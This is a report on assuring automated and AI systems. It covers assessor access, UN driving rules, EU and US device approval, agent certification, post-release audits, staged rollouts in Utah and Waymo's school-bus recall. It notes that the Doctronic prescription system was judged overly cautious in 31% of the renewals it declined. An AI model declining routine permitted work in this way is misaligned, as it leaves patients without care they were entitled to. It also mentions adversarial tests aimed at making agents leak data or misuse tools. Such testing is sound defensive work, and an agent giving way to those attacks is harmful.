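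Even with full access, an assessor cannot repeat the clinic's testing. At five minutes a decision, a pharmacist hired for a 40-hour week could check 480 of the clinic's decisions. If all were sound, the zero-failure rule would support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 160, more than 60 times the clinic's target. The assessor therefore has to rely mainly on the clinic's own evidence, and the week is better spent checking how the clinic chose and graded its cases than running a small separate test.

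According to the roadmap, companies may refuse access to protect commercial secrets, or because they do not know what an assessor needs and fear handing over too much. One technical solution is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment in which an outsider can run tests without taking the model or data away. AISI has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

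AISI cannot compel any company to take part. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the White House asked American developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days. If even a government institute can lose access, an assessor working for a clinic that rents the same model is unlikely to be able to inspect its internal workings.

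### The UN rules for automated driving

The most complete regime so far is for vehicles. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum in Geneva approved the first worldwide rules for vehicles that perform the whole driving task themselves. The rules take two legal forms, a global technical regulation and UN Regulation No. 185. Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

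An automated driving system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains. Neither phrase contains a number. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a summary from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts the forum, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describe what manufacturers must do instead:

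1. They run a safety management system that covers development, production and use on the road, and submit it to an audit.
2. They test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that each test environment, including the simulator, is credible.
3. They write a safety case that the system can perform the whole driving task safely.
4. They monitor the vehicles after release and report on how they perform. Each vehicle carries a recorder for safety data.

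The approach covers both the organisation and its product, which are often certified separately. An excellent management system cannot make up for a weak safety case, nor can good test results make up for having no way to learn of crashes.

Assessors also run confirmatory tests. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposed explanation of this part of Regulation No. 185, lets them choose scenarios based on the system's description, its operating context and the claims in its safety case. They may use simulation if the simulator is good enough. At the invented clinic, an assessor might test the claim about the letter search by misfiling a letter. But an assessor who relies mainly on the safety case to choose tests may overlook the same hazards as its writers.

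Some basic terms were still in dispute weeks before the vote. UNECE's *Information on the amendments* (2026) records that an expert from Sentient Futures asked to include animals in the definition of "other road user". The draft already listed animal behaviour among the things a system must handle, but some experts wondered whether the wider definition would require cars to respond to insects. They agreed to discuss the question again in July.

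### When the driving rules take effect

News reports gave conflicting dates for when the rules would enter into force, partly because the two instruments belong to different treaties. UN News expected it to happen in about a month, while a UN official quoted in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) expected it in January 2027.

UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 treaty, and the United Nations (2026) sent the official notice of it to the treaty's parties on 30 July 2026. The Regulation counts as adopted, and enters into force, six months after that notice unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object. The parties that took part in the June vote were unanimous, so the Regulation will almost certainly take effect at the end of January 2027. Until then, no manufacturer can hold an approval under it.

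UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3* (2026) confirms that the committee of a 1998 treaty established the global technical regulation in the June vote. The regulation does not bind manufacturers directly. Countries that voted for it have to put it through their own lawmaking, so it has no single start date. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is already writing mandatory national standards based on it. The American delegate said in January that her government would publish the draft for public comment.

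The treaties also differ in whether one country's approval is valid in another. Under the 1958 treaty, a manufacturer with an approval from one country can sell the vehicle in the other member countries without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no such arrangement. Even where an approval is valid, national traffic law determines whether the vehicle may operate without a driver.

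Authorities will start applying Regulation No. 185 without agreed guidance. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) should help them apply the rules consistently, and it advises on what counts as evidence. The forum may adopt it in March 2027, about two months after the regulation takes effect. Some countries had wanted it sooner, while others feared that changing the timetable would disrupt their consultations.

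### Why a safety case has replaced the pass mark

Older vehicle rules mostly set a test and a limit. For example, a car has to stop within a certain distance from a certain speed, and anyone with a track and a tape measure can repeat the test. According to UNECE, Japan's delegate explained in March 2026 that the new automated driving rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and reporting from the road than on strict pass-or-fail tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the American law firm Sidley, also notes that there is no single "bright-line performance metric".

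In its 2022 law on automated driving, the European Commission reasoned that the systems are so complex that regulators have to supplement tests with the manufacturer's own demonstration of safety. By the zero-failure rule, passing all of 50 randomly chosen scenarios would show, with 95% confidence, only that a car fails fewer than about 6% of scenarios like those. Passing a published list of scenarios would be even weaker evidence, because developers could train the system on it. A fixed test would also have to suit both a slow shuttle bus and a motorway lorry, and would soon be out of date.

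Replacing a fixed pass mark with a safety case has drawbacks. The public can compare two braking distances but not two safety cases, because each may define a competent driver differently. A small manufacturer cannot know in advance how much evidence will satisfy the authority. A regulator that wants to withdraw an approval has to show that the safety argument was flawed, which is harder than showing that a car failed a test.

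Much more depends on the assessor's skill, and mutual recognition spreads the effect of a weak assessor. If the least demanding authority under the 1958 treaty accepts a poor argument, the other parties have to accept the vehicle. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's competence would apply to authorities that receive approvals from abroad. According to UNECE, the British representative answered that the rules would apply only to authorities that grant approvals. A country can therefore end up relying on a judgement that its own officials lack the skill to make.

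Regulators can keep some fixed limits alongside the safety case. China's national standards will add more detailed technical requirements for cars that drive themselves, including those that still need a person ready to take over. The clinic also has a fixed limit of 20 dangerous approvals a year, which applies whatever its managers argue in the safety case. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the UN rules a beginning and not the "definitive validation of this technology".

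### Conformity assessment in the European Union

Conformity assessment is the EU's term for showing that a product meets legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. Depending on the product, the maker may do this alone or have to involve a notified body, an assessor designated by a member state. The maker then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. If a notified body took part, its four-digit number often appears beside the mark.

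The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, exams and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system without an outside assessor. The Machinery Regulation is stricter about systems that use machine learning to protect people from machines.

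| System | Who assesses it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Most stand-alone high-risk uses under the AI Act | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems under the AI Act | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards and chooses to assess itself | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own law | 2 August 2028 |
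| Machine-learned safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" under the Machinery Regulation | A notified body | 20 January 2027 |

The AI Act's original dates were August 2026 for stand-alone systems and August 2027 for products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in 2026, mainly because the standards were not ready. It also removed machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements and left the European Commission to add AI requirements through machinery law.

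A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited it in the EU's official journal, a provider who follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. The European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for the AI Act standards. Their draft on quality management was the first to reach public consultation, in October of that year. Without such standards, each provider and notified body has to decide what "an appropriate level of accuracy" means. Standards will also allow more providers of biometric systems to skip assessment by a notified body.

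A notified body that examines a system under the AI Act's own procedure has unusually strong rights. It receives the training and test data and can run its own tests if it doubts the provider's. If it cannot settle the question any other way, it can ask for the model, including its parameters.

Under the Machinery Regulation, whether a notified body must examine a learned system depends on what the system does. If it stops a robot arm when a worker comes close, it performs a safety function, and a notified body has to examine it. If it only chooses which box the arm picks up next, the maker can usually assess the machine without one. A maker could also argue that a model its developers trained once and then froze no longer shows the "self-evolving behaviour" the regulation refers to, although such a model is as hard to specify as one that still evolves.

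### Medical devices in the United States and Britain

Software that decides on treatment for individual patients usually counts as a medical device, so the clinic's AI system would probably fall under device law in both countries. American law exempts some software that only advises clinicians, if they can check the reasons for its advice. The clinic's system would not qualify for this exemption because it approves requests without a clinician.

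In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most applications itself. Manufacturers pay it a fee but cannot take their business to a rival agency. There are three main routes:

- In a 510(k) application, the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. Most AI devices have come through this route.
- In a De Novo request, it asks the FDA to classify a new kind of device of low or moderate risk. Later manufacturers can then use that device as their comparison.
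- In premarket approval, for the highest risks, it has to give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

Comparison with an existing device saves work when the two are alike, but small losses can accumulate. If a first device detected 95% of dangerous cases, and the FDA accepted each successor as equivalent even though its detection rate was 2 percentage points below its predecessor's, the fifth successor would detect 85%. GAMAB, the French railway criterion, carries a similar risk if measurement errors hide small losses and each new system becomes the baseline for the next. There might be no suitable device to compare with the clinic's system, which would then have to go through one of the other routes.

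In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency oversees the medical device market but does not approve most devices itself. Manufacturers of medium- and high-risk devices hire an approved body, a firm designated by the agency, to assess them. For the lowest-risk class, manufacturers generally declare conformity themselves and register the device. The 2002 regulations put much medical software in that class, but the government has been working on rules that would move much of it to higher classes. Great Britain also accepts many devices that carry the EU's CE mark.

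An American manufacturer therefore has one public reviewer, while a British one may be able to choose among several private reviewers, or may not need one. The FDA's review is more independent, but it covers the product and not the clinic that will use it. Under both systems, the naproxen failure could still happen, in which a letter never reaches a product that works correctly on what it receives.

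In England, National Health Service standards require the supplier of health software to write a clinical safety case, and the organisation that deploys it to write another. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, approves each one. The deploying organisation's case is the natural place to ask where hospital letters go. However, the officer may work for the organisation whose case they approve, so this is an internal check.

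Device approval also fits badly with software that changes often, and regulators have begun to approve some kinds of change in advance.

### Voluntary certificates for AI agents

Few laws require anyone to certify an AI agent that answers customers or books appointments, so companies have started to sell voluntary certificates. Buyers should first check whether a certificate covers AI. Many suppliers display a SOC 2 report, for which an accountant examines a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. A company can receive a favorable report even if its agent regularly gives bad advice.

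AIUC-1 is a standard written specifically for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that also arranges insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. Auditors review the supplier's policies and safeguards. Testers then attack the agent with inputs meant to make it leak data, invent facts, misuse its tools or produce harmful content, and they repeat these tests while the certificate is valid.

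Adversarial testing supports a claim only about the kinds of attack tried and the effort spent on them. Suppose testers made 5,000 attempts to mislead a clinic's booking agent and none succeeded. This result would not support any failure rate, because the testers chose the attacks, whereas 5,000 randomly chosen real tasks without a failure would support a rate below about 1 in 1,700. The agent might resist every attempt to extract patients' data and still book blood tests at the wrong clinic whenever two have similar names. The certificate also covers the agent only as the supplier set it up for testing, so it no longer applies once a customer connects the agent to a new tool.

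An insurer that has to pay for an AI agent's mistakes loses money if its tests are too easy, whereas an ordinary certifier mainly risks its reputation. But the insurer also has a reason to test less strictly, because it earns more in premiums by signing up more customers, and a limit on each payout reduces what it can lose. It also has little reason to measure harm that no one can claim for, such as a patient giving up after an agent misunderstands her three times.

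### The dispute over independent assurance

The British government estimates that the country's AI assurance industry had more than 500 companies in 2024 and added about £1 billion to the economy. Buyers have little way to tell which companies are good. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology found some AI assurance certifications, but none from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. Its roadmap also cites a report by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, which found that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

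Researchers at Imperial College London found that government bodies in defence and security turn to outside assessors partly because they lack skilled staff of their own. A buyer without such staff also has trouble judging the assessor. An assessor of the clinic's process must understand statistics, machine learning, prescribing and the law, and few people know all four. According to the roadmap, firms rely on training their own auditors because there is no clear way into the profession.

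The department considered certifying assessors, certifying their methods, or accrediting their firms. It chose to start with the assessors and left the certification of AI products out of the roadmap. The AI Assurance Consortium launched in June 2026 under BCS, the professional body for computing. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists the consortium's first-year tasks as a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that assessors need from clients. These are sensible preparations, but they would not yet help a patient find out whether someone competent had examined the clinic.

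There are good reasons to introduce certification slowly. The roadmap points to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, where approval took an average of six months to a year and the cost put many firms off. Large suppliers can absorb the delay and expense more easily than small ones. Certification is also static, so a firm with a certificate for an old method may be discouraged from adopting a better one. And a certificate based on immature standards might give the false impression that experts agree.

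It is also unclear how far AI needs its own assurance standards. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, notes that assessors can already apply ISAE 3000, a general international standard for assurance work, but leaves open whether this is enough. Such a standard can make an assessor independent and methodical, but it does not help the assessor judge whether planted errors resemble real ones.

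MPs have pressed for much more oversight of the most advanced models. *Guardrails for growth*, which the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Among them, the state has no legal power to demand access to models or halt a deployment, and nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims. Developers also do not have to report incidents or prove that a model is safe before releasing it. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public bodies and the company assess a model differently.

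Ministers had taken a different position in April. Asked about requiring independent assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities, a minister replied that the vast majority of AI systems need regulation at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The point of use is a reasonable place to look for problems in the clinic's process, since the naproxen failure came from how letters reached the file. But a regulator at the point of use cannot examine a rented model without the developer's help, so the powers of access the committee demanded could matter to ordinary users too.

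Whether assessment is worth the delay depends on how many unsafe systems it would catch. Suppose it would delay the clinic's launch by six months. In that time the pharmacists would make about 20 dangerous approvals and a system that just met its target would make 10, so delaying a good system would result in 10 more dangerous approvals. Suppose also that a bad system would make 60 in the six months before anyone noticed and switched it off, 40 more than the pharmacists. If the assessor catches every bad system, assessment prevents more dangerous approvals than it causes as long as more than one system in five is bad. If the assessor catches only half of them, that threshold rises to one in three.

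## Keeping the assurance valid after release

An assessor can examine a process only as it is during the assessment. This was usually enough in older engineering because, as Lee and colleagues explain, the safety argument for a finished design mostly held until the next design change or certification. A process that uses AI may change every week, sometimes without its owner's knowledge, so someone has to keep checking whether the evidence still applies.

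### What makes evidence expire

Test results are evidence about one version of a system, with particular inputs and a particular use. A new model version is the most obvious reason to doubt old results, but a small change to the surrounding system can matter as much. The invented clinic's AI system would make different decisions with the same model if the clinic told it to be lenient about early requests, or if an update to the records software made kidney results arrive blank.

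Drift is a change over time in inputs or behaviour that makes earlier evidence less relevant. It can push a process over its limit even if the AI system performs as well as before for each kind of patient. Suppose the process makes 17 dangerous approvals a year in 20,000 requests from patients on anticoagulants, and 2 in the other 180,000. If the first group grows to 30,000 requests and total requests stay at 200,000, the expected number of dangerous approvals a year rises from 19 to about 27.

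The right answers can also change even when the inputs stay the same. For example, when researchers report a new drug interaction, some requests that were previously safe to approve become dangerous.

Users adapt too. Patients may tell one another which wording gets an early painkiller approved, and a clerk may notice that requests go through faster when a certain box is empty. Because people look for what works, their behaviour can shift towards the system's weak points much faster than it would by chance.

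### Choosing which tests to repeat

If the clinic repeated every test after every change, its managers would put off useful changes, including repairs. They can use the safety case to choose which tests to repeat, because it links each claim to its evidence. For each change, they can check which claims the existing evidence no longer supports.

| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that probably still holds |
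|---|---|---|
| New model version or reworded instructions | How many dangerous requests the AI system refers, and how well pharmacists handle the new mix of referrals | The letter search's catch rate |
| New document scanners | The letter search's catch rate | The AI system's results on typed records |
| Newly acquired practice | All three, on cases from that practice | Results for the other practices, unless the pharmacists' queue grows |
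| New prescribing guidance | The labels on affected test requests, and the tests that use them | Results for other medicines |

The last column contains "probably" because parts of a process can interact in ways that the safety case does not show. The clinic should therefore also run a short test of the whole process after any change.

When the model is updated, the clinic can avoid most of the review by comparing the new version's decisions with the old version's. Suppose it replays a year's 200,000 requests and the new version approves 1,200 that the old one referred. Any new dangerous approvals must be among those 1,200, so the pharmacists read only those files, which takes about 100 hours. If none is dangerous, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence that the new version would add fewer than about 3 dangerous approvals a year. The comparison cannot detect dangerous approvals that both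 versions make, so the clinic still depends on its earlier evidence for those.

A clinic that rents its model may not know when to run this comparison. Lee and colleagues point out that when a supplier updates a model, its owner can't assume that the configuration it assured can be frozen. The best protection is a contract that requires the supplier to keep a named version available for a fixed period and to give notice before withdrawing it. Without one, the clinic has to rely on its morning check with known requests. That check will detect more updates if it compares confidence scores as well as decisions, because a new version would probably shift many of the scores even if every decision stayed the same. Some models give slightly different scores for the same request, so the clinic would first have to measure the normal variation.

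When the clinic detects an unannounced update, it should treat the model as untested. It can't send every request to the pharmacists, who have time for only about a fifth of them. It could switch to an older version or another supplier's model that it has already tested and kept ready. If it has neither, it could limit approvals to the least dangerous medicines while it runs its labelled test requests through the new version, which might take only a few hours.

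### What an audit can detect

Suppose a pharmacist checks 1,000 randomly chosen approvals a month against the full record, which takes about 83 hours. If the rate of dangerous approvals rises to 1 in 1,000, ten times the target, the chance that a month's audit finds none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. The chance of finding none in three months is 5%, but by then the process will have made about 42 dangerous approvals, twice the limit for a whole year. These percentages assume that the pharmacist recognizes every dangerous approval in the sample.

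A single finding is also hard to interpret, because a process that meets its target will still produce one now and then.

| Findings needed to raise an alarm, in 3,000 audited approvals | Chance of an alarm at the target rate | Chance of an alarm at ten times the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 95% |
| 2 | 4% | 80% |

The first rule would produce about one false alarm a year for a good process. The second would leave a one-in-five chance that a process ten times as dangerous as allowed goes unnoticed for three months. The managers might investigate after one finding and restrict the AI system after two.

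An audit of this size cannot confirm that the process still meets its target. Confirming it would take about 30 months of auditing without a finding, and the clinic would almost certainly have changed its model by then.

The clinic can find more dangerous approvals with the same number of checks if it checks high-risk patients more often. Suppose patients on anticoagulants account for 10% of approvals but half of the dangerous ones. If the pharmacist checks 500 of their approvals and 500 of everyone else's, the chance of a month without a finding falls from 37% to about 6%. However, an audit aimed at known dangers is worse at finding unfamiliar ones. If the dangerous approvals came from a new fault that affected only the other patients, the same split would raise the chance of a month without a finding from 37% to 57%.

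### Signals that arrive sooner

Managers can also watch for events that are more common than dangerous approvals, though each of these signals can be misleading. The new UN rules will require makers of automated vehicles to monitor the vehicles in service and report on them, and a clinic can do something similar for its own automated process.

| Signal | Possible warning | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
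| Overrides, in which someone reverses the system's decision | More overrides may mean worse decisions. | Fewer may mean that staff have stopped checking. |
| Near misses, in which a later check stops a dangerous approval | More near misses may mean that the AI system is getting worse. | A better check also finds more, and a broken one finds none. |
| Input statistics, such as the share of requests without a recent blood result | A change may mean that the test data no longer match real requests. | Many changes are harmless, and some dangerous ones leave the statistics alone. |

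If pharmacies phone the clinic less often to question its prescriptions, the managers could plant some test prescriptions with deliberate errors to find out why. If the pharmacies still catch these errors, the AI system has probably improved.

A month with no recorded near misses can be a sign that a safety check has failed. The letter search should stop about 65 dangerous approvals a year, or 5 to 6 a month. A working search would have less than a 1% chance of finding none in a month, so if that happens, the managers should suspect a broken scanner before they conclude that patients are safer.

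Input statistics have the opposite problem, because the clinic has so much data that trivial changes look significant. If 5% of requests usually lack a recent blood result, a month at 5.5% is about three standard errors above normal, but the reason may only be that a laboratory closed for a holiday. A clinic that tracked 100 statistics, each with a 1% monthly chance of a false alarm, would get about one a month.

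### Releasing in stages

Releasing a system in stages limits how many people a fault can affect before anyone notices. Utah is taking this approach in a one-year pilot, begun in October 2026, in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments applied to the skin (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

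An earlier Utah pilot is closer to the clinic's process. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires physicians to review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it is sent to the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it has been sent.

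Even a perfect record in these stages would support only modest claims. The table assumes one decision per patient, an unchanged system, and reviewers who miss nothing.

| Cases without a dangerous decision | Stage | Highest failure rate they leave plausible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | End of Nolla's first stage | 1 in 34 |
| 250 | End of Doctronic's first stage | 1 in 84 |
| 500 | End of Nolla's second stage | 1 in 167 |
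| 1,250 | End of Doctronic's second stage | 1 in 418 |
| 29,956 | The invented clinic's target | 1 in 10,000 |

Early stages are much better at exposing common faults than rare ones. If 1 decision in 50 were dangerous, the first 100 cases would include at least one dangerous decision 87% of the time, and the physician could stop it before it reached the patient. If the rate were 1 in 1,000, even 500 cases would probably include none, so a clinic that renewed anticoagulants could not rely on that many. Nolla's pilot may still be reasonable, because mistakes with acne creams are seldom as serious, although some of these creams are unsuitable in pregnancy.

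Doctronic's first results vary with how the physicians' reviews are counted. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases over five months, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. A clinic looking for dangerous approvals might instead count a case as doubtful if either physician objects.

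The physicians also judged each renewal using information the AI system had gathered. Doctronic checks a national prescription database, but if the system missed a recent hospital stay, the reviewer might miss it too. The naproxen approval would have passed review in this way. The physicians worked for Doctronic, and Utah has since begun an independent evaluation, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst.

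Physicians thought the system was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew, and one of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might help patients, but the first stage would not have tested the added approvals. The company should then restart the count of clean cases, at least for those approvals.

The agreement requires a review of every decision in the second stage, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10%. A 10% sample would add only about 100 cases to the first 250, enough to support a limit of about 1 in 117 instead of 1 in 418.

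In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking for the Doctronic pilot to be suspended and complaining that the board had learned of it only after it went live. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that Doctronic must show safety in the first phase before starting the second. Officials should set the criteria for showing safety before the results come in, because the condition is only as strict as those criteria.

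Britain may adopt stages more widely. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (September 2026), a set of recommendations to the British medical device regulator, proposed staged authorisation, in which a product reaches more patients as evidence about it accumulates. The commission's chairs, a hospital doctor and a general practitioner, wrote that they had considered the impact of AI on everyone and not only on the majority. Stages make it harder to account for everyone, because developers naturally start with easy cases. If the clinic began with healthy adults taking one medicine each, 10,000 good decisions would provide little evidence about decisions for an 80-year-old taking ten.

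### Changes approved in advance

Stages apply to a new product, but an approved product will change too. If the US FDA had to review a medical device every time its AI was retrained, manufacturers might leave known faults in place to avoid the paperwork. A 2022 law therefore allows the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without submitting a new application.

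In its guidance, finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe each planned change. The manufacturer should also set out how it will collect data, and how it will retrain, test and release the new version, including the results that version must achieve. Finally, it should assess the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

For the clinic's AI system, a plan might allow retraining every three months on newly labelled requests. Under the plan, the manufacturer could release a new version only if that version referred all of 748 fresh dangerous requests and no more than 15% of safe ones. If the original approval covered only adults, the manufacturer would need a new application before using the system for children. It would usually need one to change the plan itself, too. The plan would not cover a supplier's unannounced update to a rented model,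 because the manufacturer would have had no chance to test it first.

A plan can still let a bad version through if the manufacturer keeps testing new ones. A version that misses 0.4% of dangerous requests, the most the clinic allows, has about a 5% chance of passing the 748-request test. If the manufacturer trained 12 such versions and tested each on fresh requests, the chance that at least one passed would be 46%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or make the test harder after each failure. Reusing the same 748 requests would be worse, since developers would gradually fit the system to them.

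The law prevents one kind of gradual decline. Another manufacturer that wants to show its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one may compare it only with the version the FDA reviewed, not with versions changed later under a plan.

An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in 2020, before the law existed, and its manufacturer used a plan of this kind to modify it later. Other manufacturers have since obtained plans, many of them for software that analyses medical images. The public usually sees only a summary of a plan, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether its tests are strict enough.

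### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator.

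Waymo designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. This caused no trouble with school buses until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes moved off because its software determined that the car was blocking the bus.

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, after noticing that the cars were passing stopped buses more often. On 30 October the company decided to release a repair outside its normal schedule, and it finished installing the repair on 17 November, eight weeks after the first case. Police had issued 12 citations by then, but no car had hit anyone. In December Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. The recall was a formality in practice because Waymo owned all the vehicles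 and had already updated them.

The fault seems to have begun with the requirements. Waymo wanted its cars to stay stopped for a school bus and also to keep out of the bus's way, but it had not made sure that the first requirement always took priority. The repair made sure that it did. During a hazard analysis, engineers could have found the conflict by asking what would happen if a car stopped for a bus but did not wait long enough, which is a standard question in STPA.

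Tests of the August release then did not expose the conflict. The recall report does not describe those tests, so the reason is uncertain. The release changed prediction, so engineers who repeated only the prediction tests might have seen nothing wrong. A test of the whole car could also have missed the fault if it ended when the car stopped.

Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), but those miles came before the faulty release, so this long safety record could not reveal the fault. Crash statistics would not have revealed it afterwards either, since there were no crashes.

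The violations continued after the repair. The school district in Austin, Texas, complained in a letter published by NHTSA that five had occurred after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours of tests with two cars. An official told School Transportation News (*Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*) that two or three more violations followed. Such a short test could easily miss a remaining fault. If the cars still illegally passed a bus in 1 encounter in 100, a test of 60 encounters would show no violations more than half the time.

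At least one later violation had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus, and its software sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. This account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the American accident investigator. Waymo had repaired one cause of the hazard, but in this case the software correctly referred the question to a person, who got it wrong. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so comparing the Waymo car with the drivers around it would have made its behaviour look ordinary.

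In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. Most of the violations NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The repair may still have had an effect, because the period after it was much longer than the eight weeks before. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). To determine whether the repair worked, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period.

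The Austin district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school travel hours until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused because it believed its repairs were sufficient. Waymo was more cautious in 2026, when some of its cars drove at speed into construction zones on freeways. It restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes, and then issued a recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes. The car might fail to recognise the construction zone, or it might give too much priority to avoiding another hazard. The second cause resembles the conflict that had sent cars past the school buses.
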